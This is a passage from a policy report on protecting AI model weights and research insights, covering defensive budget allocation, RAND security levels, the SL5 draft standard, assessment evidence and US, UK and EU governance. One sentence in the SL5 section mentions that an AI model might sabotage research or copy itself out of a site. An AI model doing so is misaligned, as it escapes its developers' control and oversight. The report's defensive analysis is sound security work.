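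Whether separate owners spend too much or too little on security therefore depends partly on what they hold. Firms with different secrets tend to spend too much because they divert attackers to one another, while firms with copies of the same secret tend to spend too little because they rely on one another. Two AI developers that rent space from the same cloud company could have both problems at once. A government that wanted to correct their spending would need to know which problem was larger, because a subsidy would reduce underspending but make overspending worse.

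### Random patrols

Levelling works well when the defender can buy protection in small amounts, but guards are harder to divide. Suppose the defender has one patrol for two buildings, and a successful attack would cause a loss of 60 at the first or 30 at the second. An attack fails if the patrol is at the targeted building and succeeds if it isn't. If the patrol always stays at the first building, the attacker goes to the second and causes a loss of 30.

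The owner can do better by choosing the patrol's location at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of the first building and a one-third chance of the second. An attack on the first then causes an expected loss of 1/3 × 60 = 20, and an attack on the second causes 2/3 × 30 = 20. This levels the expected losses again, by dividing the patrol's time instead of money. The attacker may learn the odds by watching for months, but still won't know where the patrol will be tomorrow. If the owner used a fixed rota with the same proportions, an attacker who worked it out could strike whichever building was unguarded.

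Los Angeles International Airport put the idea into practice in 2007. Its police began using ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California, to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. The program varies the schedule at random but sends officers more often to the places where an attack would do more harm. People find this hard to do by hand because they tend to fall into patterns without noticing.

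There is good reason to think such schedules are harder to predict, but much less evidence that they prevent attacks. Officers have found guns in vehicles at the airport's checkpoints, so the checkpoints can catch armed people. But a schedule drawn up by hand might have caught as many, and most drivers with guns aren't planning an attack. Gunmen killed people at the airport in 2002, before the program, and in 2013, after it came into use, but two attacks are far too few for a comparison. If an airport averaged one attack a decade without the program, it would need about 30 years without an attack before the chance of such a run by luck alone fell to 5%.

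Other organisations have adopted similar programs. Freeman, Conitzer and colleagues describe a growing variety of real uses for the underlying algorithms. Adoption suggests that security managers find the programs practical, but not necessarily that the programs prevent attacks, since managers also have trouble counting attacks that didn't happen.

Freeman and colleagues also studied defenders who reveal some information about where the guards are. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on 40% of days. A thief gains 1 from breaking in on an unguarded day and loses 1 on a guarded day, and so expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from trying. The owner puts up a "guarded today" sign on every guarded day and on just under two-thirds of the unguarded ones. When the sign is up, the chance of a guard is slightly more than half, so the thief stays away. The thief breaks in when there is no sign, but that happens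 on only about 20% of days. The owner has cut the daily chance of a successful break-in from 60% to about 20% without spending any more on guards.

This works only if the thief knows the policy and believes the owner sticks to it. The owner will be tempted to put the sign up every day, and once thieves realise that, they no longer learn anything from it.

### Whether to hide or display protection

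Bier and colleagues concluded that a defender should make its protection public. They reasoned that a defender who reveals how it divides its budget can still choose the division that would have been best in secret, so it does no worse by revealing it. Usually another division is even better, because it can steer the attacker away from the most valuable sites.

With the four sites, the owner could try to beat levelling by secretly spending all 12 units on A. An attacker who still thinks A is the weakest will go there, and the expected loss will be only 20. An attacker who guesses the plan will go to B, where the expected loss is 30. The gamble has a lower expected loss than levelling, at 26.7, if the owner puts the chance that the attacker won't guess above one-third. But an attacker can reason the same way, and contractors and building work may reveal the plan. Levelling keeps the expected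 loss at 26.7 or less even if the attacker learns everything.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the attacker doesn't know the sites well. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell considered a defender who knows about weaknesses that the attacker doesn't. Spending more at a weak site makes an attack there less damaging, but may also show the attacker that the site is weak. Powell found that secrecy generally matters more. As Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) explain, the defender then divides the money without regard to vulnerability, so that the attacker can't infer anything from it. Levelling divides it according to vulnerability, because it assumes the attacker already knows which sites are weak.

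Protection can also reveal where the valuable things are. If a firm keeps its model weights in one of ten ordinary-looking data centres, a new wall around that one helps a thief find them. Bier suggests concealing the spending or protecting some worthless targets as decoys. Computer security teams already use "honey pots", machines set up to look as though they hold something valuable. She also warns that some hackers and terrorists prefer well-defended targets for the prestige, so visible protection would attract them.

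An owner can combine the two approaches. Fences, checkpoints and the existence of random patrols are hard to hide and may deter attackers, so the owner loses little by making them obvious. It makes more sense to keep secret which building holds the weights, where tonight's patrol will be and which weaknesses haven't been fixed. It also makes sense to hide a bad division of the budget until it is corrected, because an attacker who saw it would know where to attack.

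### Attackers with different aims

Levelling keeps one attacker indifferent between several sites, but it can waste money when different attackers want different things. Suppose a thief is interested only in a research office, where the expected loss is 80, and a saboteur only in a data centre, where it is 60. The owner has 12 units of budget, and each unit reduces the expected loss by 5 at either site. Levelling would give eight units to the office and four to the data centre, leaving an expected loss of 40 at each.

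But neither attacker will switch targets. If there will be one attack, and a 75% chance that the thief makes it, the owner does better to spend the whole budget on the office. The expected loss from an attack by the thief then falls to 20 and the expected loss from one by the saboteur stays at 60, for an average of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. Levelling would be right again if a single attacker were willing to commit either theft or sabotage. An owner should therefore level the sites that each attacker would accept as substitutes, then compare the attackers by how likely they are and how much the next unit of spending would reduce the harm from each.

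Some spending protects against more than one threat. A check on contractors' passes may stop both thieves and saboteurs, so its benefits against each should be added together. Powell's model covers a related case in which a threat is partly deliberate and partly natural, such as disease from bioterrorism and from ordinary outbreaks. Backup power at a data centre similarly helps after either a storm or an attack on the substation.

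Several attempts on the same secret increase the risk of theft. After the owner copied A's secrets to B and divided the budget to equalize the risk, an attack on either site had a 0.35 chance of success. If two thieves make independent attempts, one at each site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65² = 0.58, and the expected loss rises from 35 to 58. Equal chances of success at A and B are still best, so the owner should keep the division of nine units and three.

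Estimating what several attackers want is difficult. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) uses experts' rankings of targets to infer how much weight terrorists might give to each attribute. Experts may find it easier to say that a thief would prefer one site to another than to give the probability of an attack. But the weights depend on the experts' opinions, so an owner should check how much the division of the budget changes when the experts disagree.

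At least one proposal to the US government, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, sets out a model for dividing a biodefence budget to minimise the greatest risk that an intelligent, adaptive attacker could cause. Such a model requires an estimate of how much each investment would reduce vulnerability, and for many kinds of protection nobody has measured that.

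## How can the vulnerability of an AI site be measured?

To divide a budget among sites, an owner needs to know the probability that an attack on each one would succeed. The closest measure in common use for AI sites is a security level from 1 to 5. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (2024) based mainly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. A level describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Converting a level into a probability requires further evidence, some of which is hard to get.

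### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. It defines each security level by the attacker with the same number, so an SL3 system can probably stop an OC3 attack. In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same grades:

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
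|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate (or an insider with fewer resources) | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The steps between grades are unequal, with the attacker's budget rising tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Averaging levels across sites also makes no sense, because a firm that keeps the same weights at an SL3 site and an SL5 site has only SL3 protection for those weights.

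OC3 includes employees who turn against the firm. They have much less money than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. RAND puts both in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A site that could stop any criminal gang but not a disloyal engineer would therefore fall short of SL3.

The budgets can also make a site look safer than it is. States build tools once and reuse them, as RAND points out, so an operation budgeted at $5 million may cost a state far less. A state might therefore break into a site even if it values the secrets there at only $1 million.

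### How RAND assigned the levels

RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. They range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely to work.

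The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They had to imagine a single attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reached them. An owner can therefore use the scores to compare attackers, but not to measure the vulnerability of a particular AI site.

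RAND introduced each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for the vector it guards against. If a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, protection against it starts at SL4, and a firm aiming for SL3 can leave it out. If the experts had settled on 1 for OC4, protection would start at SL5. A small difference of opinion can therefore move an expensive measure up or down a level. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5.

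Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND, which calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, threw out scores that contradicted known attacks. It then adjusted the levels in further discussions with experts, without a strict formula, to account for how measures affect one another and the need for a backup when one fails.

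Assessing a real organisation takes more judgement. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, but RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A firm may meet the same goal with a different measure, which one assessor might accept and another reject. Assessors should agree, however, that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### What a level leaves uncertain

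RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" an OC3 attack, but doesn't say how likely. Suppose "likely" means that nine out of ten attempts fail. If five groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Two people could therefore agree that a site is at SL3 but disagree about whether its weights are safe, because they expect different numbers of attempts.

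The number of defences is also an unreliable guide. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently fails against a certain attacker 30% of the time, the chance that every layer fails is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. But if there is a 1% chance that a dishonest administrator can switch off every layer, the chance of a breach can't fall below 1%, however many layers the firm adds. An assessor should therefore check for shared weaknesses as well as count the layers.

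The experts largely agreed on the measures against weak attackers (SL1 and SL2), but much less on those against strong ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. The scale therefore gives a fairly clear idea of a site's vulnerability to criminals but a poor idea of its vulnerability to a determined state.

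RAND's levels also cover only the theft of weights, so an owner who fears sabotage needs a separate estimate. The same measures can leave a site more vulnerable in one country than in another. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations there.

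### Why insights are harder to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5. They consulted 20 experts through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. They list 44 attack vectors, six of which are specific to insights, mainly because people can pass an insight on in words.

Size helps protect model weights from theft, a protection that an insight may lack. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was a valuable idea but simple enough that it could have leaked in an overheard phone call. How easily an insight leaks also depends on how many people need it for their work, where they keep it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product.

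The experts judged several of the vectors feasible even for OC1, because these depend more on the firm's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Each expert said whether a vector was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a score on a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack was possible, even though the attack could still fail most of the time.

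The main protection for insights is to limit what each person knows. ISL1 and ISL2 add little to ordinary good practice, and staff would begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how a laboratory works, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication. A firm might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, so an assessor should record the two levels separately.

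The vulnerability of research insights is hard to score site by site, because researchers carry what they know home and to conferences. Inspecting the locks, guards and computers at a research office measures only part of the risk to the insights developed there.

### The SL5 standard

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators, finished a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft has 43 controls in ten families, such as access, staff and supply chains, and adds to NIST's SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

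The draft starts with facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A firm can't easily add continuous walls and shielding against electronic eavesdropping to a finished data centre. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins, so a developer must ask for them long before it buys the chips. A system for vetting and monitoring staff also takes time to build. The 43 controls are therefore only the most urgent ones, and a laboratory that met them all could still fall short of SL5.

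An assessor can check some of the requirements by measurement. The draft puts the weights in isolated computer systems, each within a single facility, and calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying out a 5-terabyte model would take about 58 days, even if nobody noticed. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 19 months. The draft leaves each organisation to choose the speed. An engineer can test the limit, which makes it better evidence than a rule against copying. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the results that researchers need to send out, and it doesn't protect against theft by another route. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits, and some called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

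Other requirements depend more on trust. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a state, and suggest government may have to help. They also let a firm's own chief security officer or site manager certify its facilities, but list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Their doubt about self-certification is reasonable, because the US grid standard requires even the owners of critical electricity substations to use an outside reviewer, and they face less capable attackers than OC5.

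The draft also uses "SL5" more broadly than RAND does, to cover sabotage and the theft of research as well as the theft of weights. It acknowledges that an AI model might sabotage research or copy itself out of a site, but this version has no measures specifically for that. Anyone claiming that a site meets SL5 should therefore state which definition they are using and which kinds of attack the claim covers.

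### What existing standards miss

An AI data centre can meet a respected security standard and still protect its model weights poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found that many existing controls still apply but were designed for a different kind of facility. Ordinary security relies heavily on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but training sends enormous amounts of data between chips inside the network, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that let them resume training after a failure. The foundation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the protection of checkpoints, so an auditor could correctly certify a site without examining how it protects them.

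The foundation recommends adapting existing standards, as the SL5 draft does. NIST has taken a similar approach in its July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, starting from its earlier work on supercomputers and looking for threats that are new or greater in AI data centres. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to related work. It has no levels or scores, so an owner can use it to look for gaps but not to rank two data centres. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026, and its details may change.

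Rented data centres are harder to assess because no single party can see all of a site's security. NIST describes a "trust dilemma" among the model's owner, the data-centre operator and the customers. The owner wants to protect its weights, the customers want to protect their data, and the operator wants to protect the building's systems from both. A developer may therefore have to rely on the operator's account of the site's security when scoring it.

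### Where developers stand

There are few public estimates of developers' current security. In her talk *Security*, dated 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier laboratories at "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were at a much lower level. She said this was her own estimate and that the information was not public. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she was in contact with the laboratories, but she also had a reason to stress how much work remained.

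The estimate is now well over a year old. Developers have since announced stronger protection, but an announcement doesn't show that the measures work. Thiergart's estimate is also for companies as a whole, and a developer may protect its main training centre much better than a rented site or a small office.

If the estimate was right, many laboratories were partway through the step that matters most for protection against insiders. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop insiders, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. RAND's list for SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a laboratory that allowed this would miss an SL2 measure, even if it had adopted several from SL3.

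### Checklists, audits, tests and incidents

An assessor who wants to get from a level to a probability has several kinds of evidence to choose from:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Which protections are missing | Listed protections may not work |
| Audit | Whether protections were in place that day | Things change, and auditors check only a sample |
| Adversarial test | Whether a particular team could get in | A real attacker may be more capable |
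| Incident record | Which attacks the owner discovered | The best attacks may go unnoticed |
| Near misses | Which defences failed and which held | The owner has to notice the attempt |

A **checklist** is more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that a site is secure. A site that lacks a basic measure is probably highly vulnerable, but a site that passes every item could still have almost any chance of being successfully attacked. The State Department learned this when auditors compared its embassy paperwork with the actual buildings.

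An **audit** adds an inspection of the site, but the auditor can't check everything. Suppose 20 of a data centre's 1,000 servers have the wrong settings, and an auditor examines 50 at random. The auditor has about a 35% chance of missing all 20, and an attacker may need only one. Audit results also go out of date. NIST calls traditional audits point-in-time snapshots and recommends continuous checks, because AI systems change so often. It also reports that attackers now start exploiting newly published software flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, so a site found secure one week could be vulnerable the next.

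An **adversarial test**, in which the owner hires people to try to break in, is the most direct evidence of whether an attack would succeed. RAND requires harder tests at each level: outside reviews at SL2, an elite external team with access to designs and code at SL3, and attempts to get the weights out of the system at SL4. If the testers break in, a similar attacker could too, unless the owner fixes the weakness. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because even if ten independent tests of equal difficulty all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 26% (using the same 5% cut-off as for the sites that reported no thefts). Thirty failures would lower that limit to about 10%.

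The owner can learn more from the same number of tests by testing each stage of an attack separately. Suppose a theft has three stages, and an attacker who reaches a stage has a 0.5 chance of getting through the first, 0.4 the second and 0.3 the third. The whole attack then has a 0.06 chance of success, so ten complete tests would probably produce no successes. If the owner starts some testers at the later stages, they can measure those defences without first beating the earlier ones.

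Owners can't learn much from testing about a site's vulnerability to OC5 attacks. A firm can hire ten experts for several months, roughly the effort behind an OC3 attack, but not the thousand experts for several years that an OC5 attack could involve. Testers must also obey the law. To estimate vulnerability to the strongest attackers, owners have to extrapolate from tests that simulate weaker ones or rely on expert judgment, which is why RAND wants SL4 testers to have experience with intelligence agencies.

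An **incident record** documents real attacks but is a biased sample of them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If amateurs attack a site 100 times and always fail, while a state attacks twice and succeeds both times without anyone noticing, the owner's record shows 100 attempts and no successes. An analyst using a record as evidence of vulnerability needs to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and to separate them by type of attacker.

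**Near misses**, in which an attacker gets past some defences before another stops the attack, help show how strong each layer of security is. If 40 attackers get past the first layer, two get past the second and none gets past the third, the second layer has failed in 5% of the recorded cases. A list of completed thefts would include none of these attacks. But failed attacks can be hard to recognise in the largest AI data centres, where NIST says hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Firms would also need to describe incidents the same way to combine their records, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends a common set of categories because none exists.

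With all this evidence, an owner can give a range for each grade of attacker instead of a single figure. Suppose an OC3 theft has a 0.05 to 0.15 chance of success at site M and a 0.3 to 0.5 chance at site N. N is more vulnerable to OC3 theft, wherever in those ranges the true figures lie. For an OC4 theft, the ranges might be 0.3 to 0.9 at M and 0.5 to 0.95 at N, which overlap so much that the owner can't be sure which site is weaker. More tests could narrow the OC3 ranges, but the owner can already rank the two sites against criminals. The money would be better spent on testers with experience of state attacks, who might find a difference between M and N for OC4 thefts.

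## Who decides today which AI sites are protected, and who pays?

The owner of a private AI site in the United States decides how well to protect it and pays most of the cost. Federal agencies give advice, share some intelligence and control a few matters such as foreign investment. No agency has announced a programme that ranks private AI sites by risk or pays for their walls and guards.

### What the June 2026 orders assign

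President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Perkins Coie's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's guide, divides it into three parts: better cyber defences for government systems, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they deploy a frontier model, and action against criminal misuse of AI. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI in the national security agencies. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written by an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes the division of work:

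| Agency | Main tasks | What private AI sites might get |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; works with willing companies on security | Help with vetting staff, testing defences and hardening data centres |
| Treasury | Runs a clearinghouse for software flaws | Faster repairs to the software they use |
| CISA | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies; helps infrastructure owners get security tools | Tools and advice |
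| Energy Department | Commissions high-security computing facilities | Nothing directly, since these serve national security agencies |
| NIST | Advises on the voluntary framework and on a test of models' cyber skills | Nothing directly under the order |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's tasks concern attacks, and are meant to protect other people's computers from AI models. They do less to protect the sites that hold the models.

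The NSA's work with companies comes closest to site protection. But Horizon lists vetting and hardening only as things this work *could* include, and only companies that want help will get it. A developer with a strong security team is probably more likely to ask for help than one that doesn't know how exposed it is, so the help may not go to the companies where it would reduce risk the most.

AI sites have no equivalent of the Energy Department's Project Armor, which MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes as a five-year initiative to assess important energy sites and upgrade their physical and cyber security. A power station could therefore get federal help with its defences while the AI data centre it supplies gets none.

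The latest federal announcement doesn't change this. On 2 December the administration said it was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure owners to prepare for attacks that use AI. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) connects the statement to a move to new encryption standards, which eight large technology companies endorsed the same day. Better encryption is useful at every site, but it doesn't prevent drone attacks or the bribery of engineers.

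### Rules that already bind owners

Several federal laws affect AI sites without setting a general level of protection. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment and of property deals near military installations, Justice Department rules on sensitive data, and export controls. These mostly limit who can own, supply or use a site. A cloud company that hosts federal systems must also meet federal physical security requirements. But the think tank American Security Project notes in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

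The government has more power as a customer. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, which it can write into contracts. This could protect sites that serve the military, but a developer without military contracts could ignore the standards even if its weights were equally valuable. Section 1543 requires a Pentagon study by December 2026 on how to deter cyberattacks against defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them, but neither section ranks private sites.

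States have gone further on disclosure. Pillsbury, another law firm, names New York and California among the states that have passed laws regulating frontier models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but not to hire an outside auditor to check. They must report unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so theft by a foreign state might go unreported. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily displace certain state AI laws, possibly including some of these rules.

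Such disclosures cover a company's models, not its individual sites. This is reasonable, because publishing details of each building's defences would help attackers. But it means that state officials can't tell from the published policies which site most needs an upgrade.

### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, each with a lead agency. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for adding AI. It points to unusual threats, such as corrupted training data and stolen weights, and argues that many services depend on a small number of models, so one compromised model could affect them all. The group also argues that companies have good commercial reasons to protect their own property, but that this protection stops at their perimeter. Its proposed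 sector includes laboratories, data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the systems that deliver AI to customers.

The American Security Project wants a narrower sector that contains only AI data centres. It would use the size threshold from a 2025 executive order on building permits, which covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Its main worry is that government and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI, so an outage could stop important work. The threshold makes sense for outages but is a poor guide to the risk of theft. It would exclude small data centres even if they held the same weights as large ones, and it would exclude research offices that hold many algorithmic insights.

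CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, sees AI as a capability that critical infrastructure makes possible, not as a sector. But in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* he says that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gives communications and data centres as examples. He wants CISA to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm, instead of on whole industries, which is closer to a ranked list than to a sector. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up on who* reports that in March he had already played down sector roles, arguing that relationships should decide which agency leads.

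Andersen's description is incomplete because AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky point out in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the operators of power grids and transport systems increasingly need AI. If a grid operator can't balance supply without a model, a failure of the model also disrupts the grid. This is a reason to protect the AI services that infrastructure operators use, but not necessarily every laboratory and chip factory.

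The two sides are closer on data centres than their labels suggest. Data centres already fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, according to Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on 29 April. CISA leads the government's work with both sectors, so the American Security Project overstates the gap when it argues that no federal agency is responsible for data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead the new sector too, which would put CISA in charge of many sites it is already supposed to look after.

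Earlier proposals for new sectors have failed. In 2024 officials declined to create one for space because space systems were already part of so many other sectors, and rejected one for the bioeconomy because its risks weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks, and that few other industries have anything like model weights to lose. This argument is persuasive for weights but weaker for buildings, since a drone or a power cut threatens an AI data centre in much the same way as any other data centre.

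### What designation would and would not change

A designated sector gets a lead agency and easier access to federal help. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that this help includes incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects designation to bring AI under federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. It also wants officials to identify the sector's systemically important entities, which would again produce a list of companies rather than sites.

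Designation as a sector would not by itself fund security measures or require owners to adopt them. The American Security Project says lead agencies can set minimum security requirements, but their power to enforce them depends on other laws and varies by sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which suggests that it doesn't expect designation to be enough. It also wants a task force to audit the physical, cyber and staff security of AI data centres. Those audits would probably do more to protect sites than designation would, because officials would learn where security was weak.

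Some of the benefits are available without designation. Visner (2026) told the April hearing that the space industry has a watch centre in Colorado Springs that collects and shares threat warnings, even though space is still not a sector. Leading AI developers share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House hearing on 4 June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels before creating new institutions. Most of the testimony at that hearing concerned attacks that use AI. Joyce (2026), for example, described Google's discovery that criminals had used a model to help find and exploit an unknown software flaw. Making such attacks easier could raise both threat and vulnerability at AI sites, but neither witness proposed a way to decide which sites to protect.

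Adding AI companies to an existing sector would be quicker than creating a new one. In July the government introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace the advisory council where companies had discussed security with officials until the administration suspended it in 2025. According to Hayden, CISA's director can use ANCHOR-CI to add individual companies to existing sectors. A laboratory could therefore join the information technology sector without the president having to decide which agency should lead on AI. Hayden expects agencies to fight over that role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy.

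CISA may have too few staff to do much for a new sector. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the April hearing that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, and that the president's 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by another $707 million. The same budget would cut its work with outside organisations by 65%. CISA has since tried to rebuild, and Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported nearly 200 job offers in June. But Horizon estimates that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year. CISA's public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, which suggests that a plan for AI might not keep up with the technology.

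### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordinated help in an emergency. The designation itself did not create a fund for upgrades or require data centres to meet a security standard. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would impose security and incident-reporting duties on most data centres of 1 megawatt or more. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for data centres that a company runs only for itself.

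The British approach protects data centres whether or not they run AI. This avoids arguments about what counts as an AI site, but it has the same weakness in protecting against theft as the American Security Project's threshold. A 20-megawatt site that stores shopping records would have the same basic duties as one that holds frontier weights.

The European Union's AI Act bases security duties on the model. The maker of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate law, NIS2, sets security duties for cloud and data-centre companies.

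Because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, the duty can cover a data centre in Texas. An American company could therefore have a clearer legal duty under EU law than under US law to protect the building that holds its weights. But the requirement for "adequate" protection is vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, requires each developer to specify which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code doesn't clearly require protection against the most capable states, and a regulator in Brussels would have trouble inspecting a site in Texas.

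Neither the British nor the European system ranks sites by which to upgrade first. The British system could become a graded standard based mainly on size, and the European one resembles a graded standard based on the model. Under both, the owner still pays for most of the protection.

### The proposal for a national effort

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a much larger role for the US government. Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, wants the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year effort to make SL5 possible, covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and security operations. The tools would be ready in case a model becomes vital to national security, but not every developer would have to use them now.

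Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether an existing site could be converted. They would then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train large ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and operated with companies, much like the national laboratories. Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't copy. These tests would give owners some of the evidence about top-level attackers that they currently lack.

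Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but gives no figure for the other parts of the plan. He doesn't separate the cost of SL5 protection from the cost of the data centre. A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions even with ordinary security, so his estimate gives little idea of how much the protection would add. Starting with the feasibility study and the pilots makes sense partly because they would provide an estimate of that added cost before the government committed to the rest.

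The American Security Project gives a much smaller estimate, that AI data centres need another $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030, but supports it only with a general guide to data-centre prices. By its own count, more than $500 billion has already gone into new US data centres, so $2 billion would be less than 0.4% of that. If the estimate is roughly right, companies can easily afford basic protection, and the obstacle is that they have no reason to buy it.

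### Firms, customers or taxpayers

Firms currently pay for security and recover what they can from customers. A firm that spends more than its rivals may lose business if it raises prices, but a rule that binds every developer lets them all pass on some of the cost. Taxpayers also contribute by funding the NSA and CISA staff who help firms for free.

Grants for site security are hard to defend when the recipients are among the richest companies in the world. Pendleton and colleagues think the current AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost of making the technology more resilient, but that changes will become harder and more expensive if they are delayed. The usual argument for public money, that society gets most of the benefit, is just as good a reason to make firms pay for the protection.

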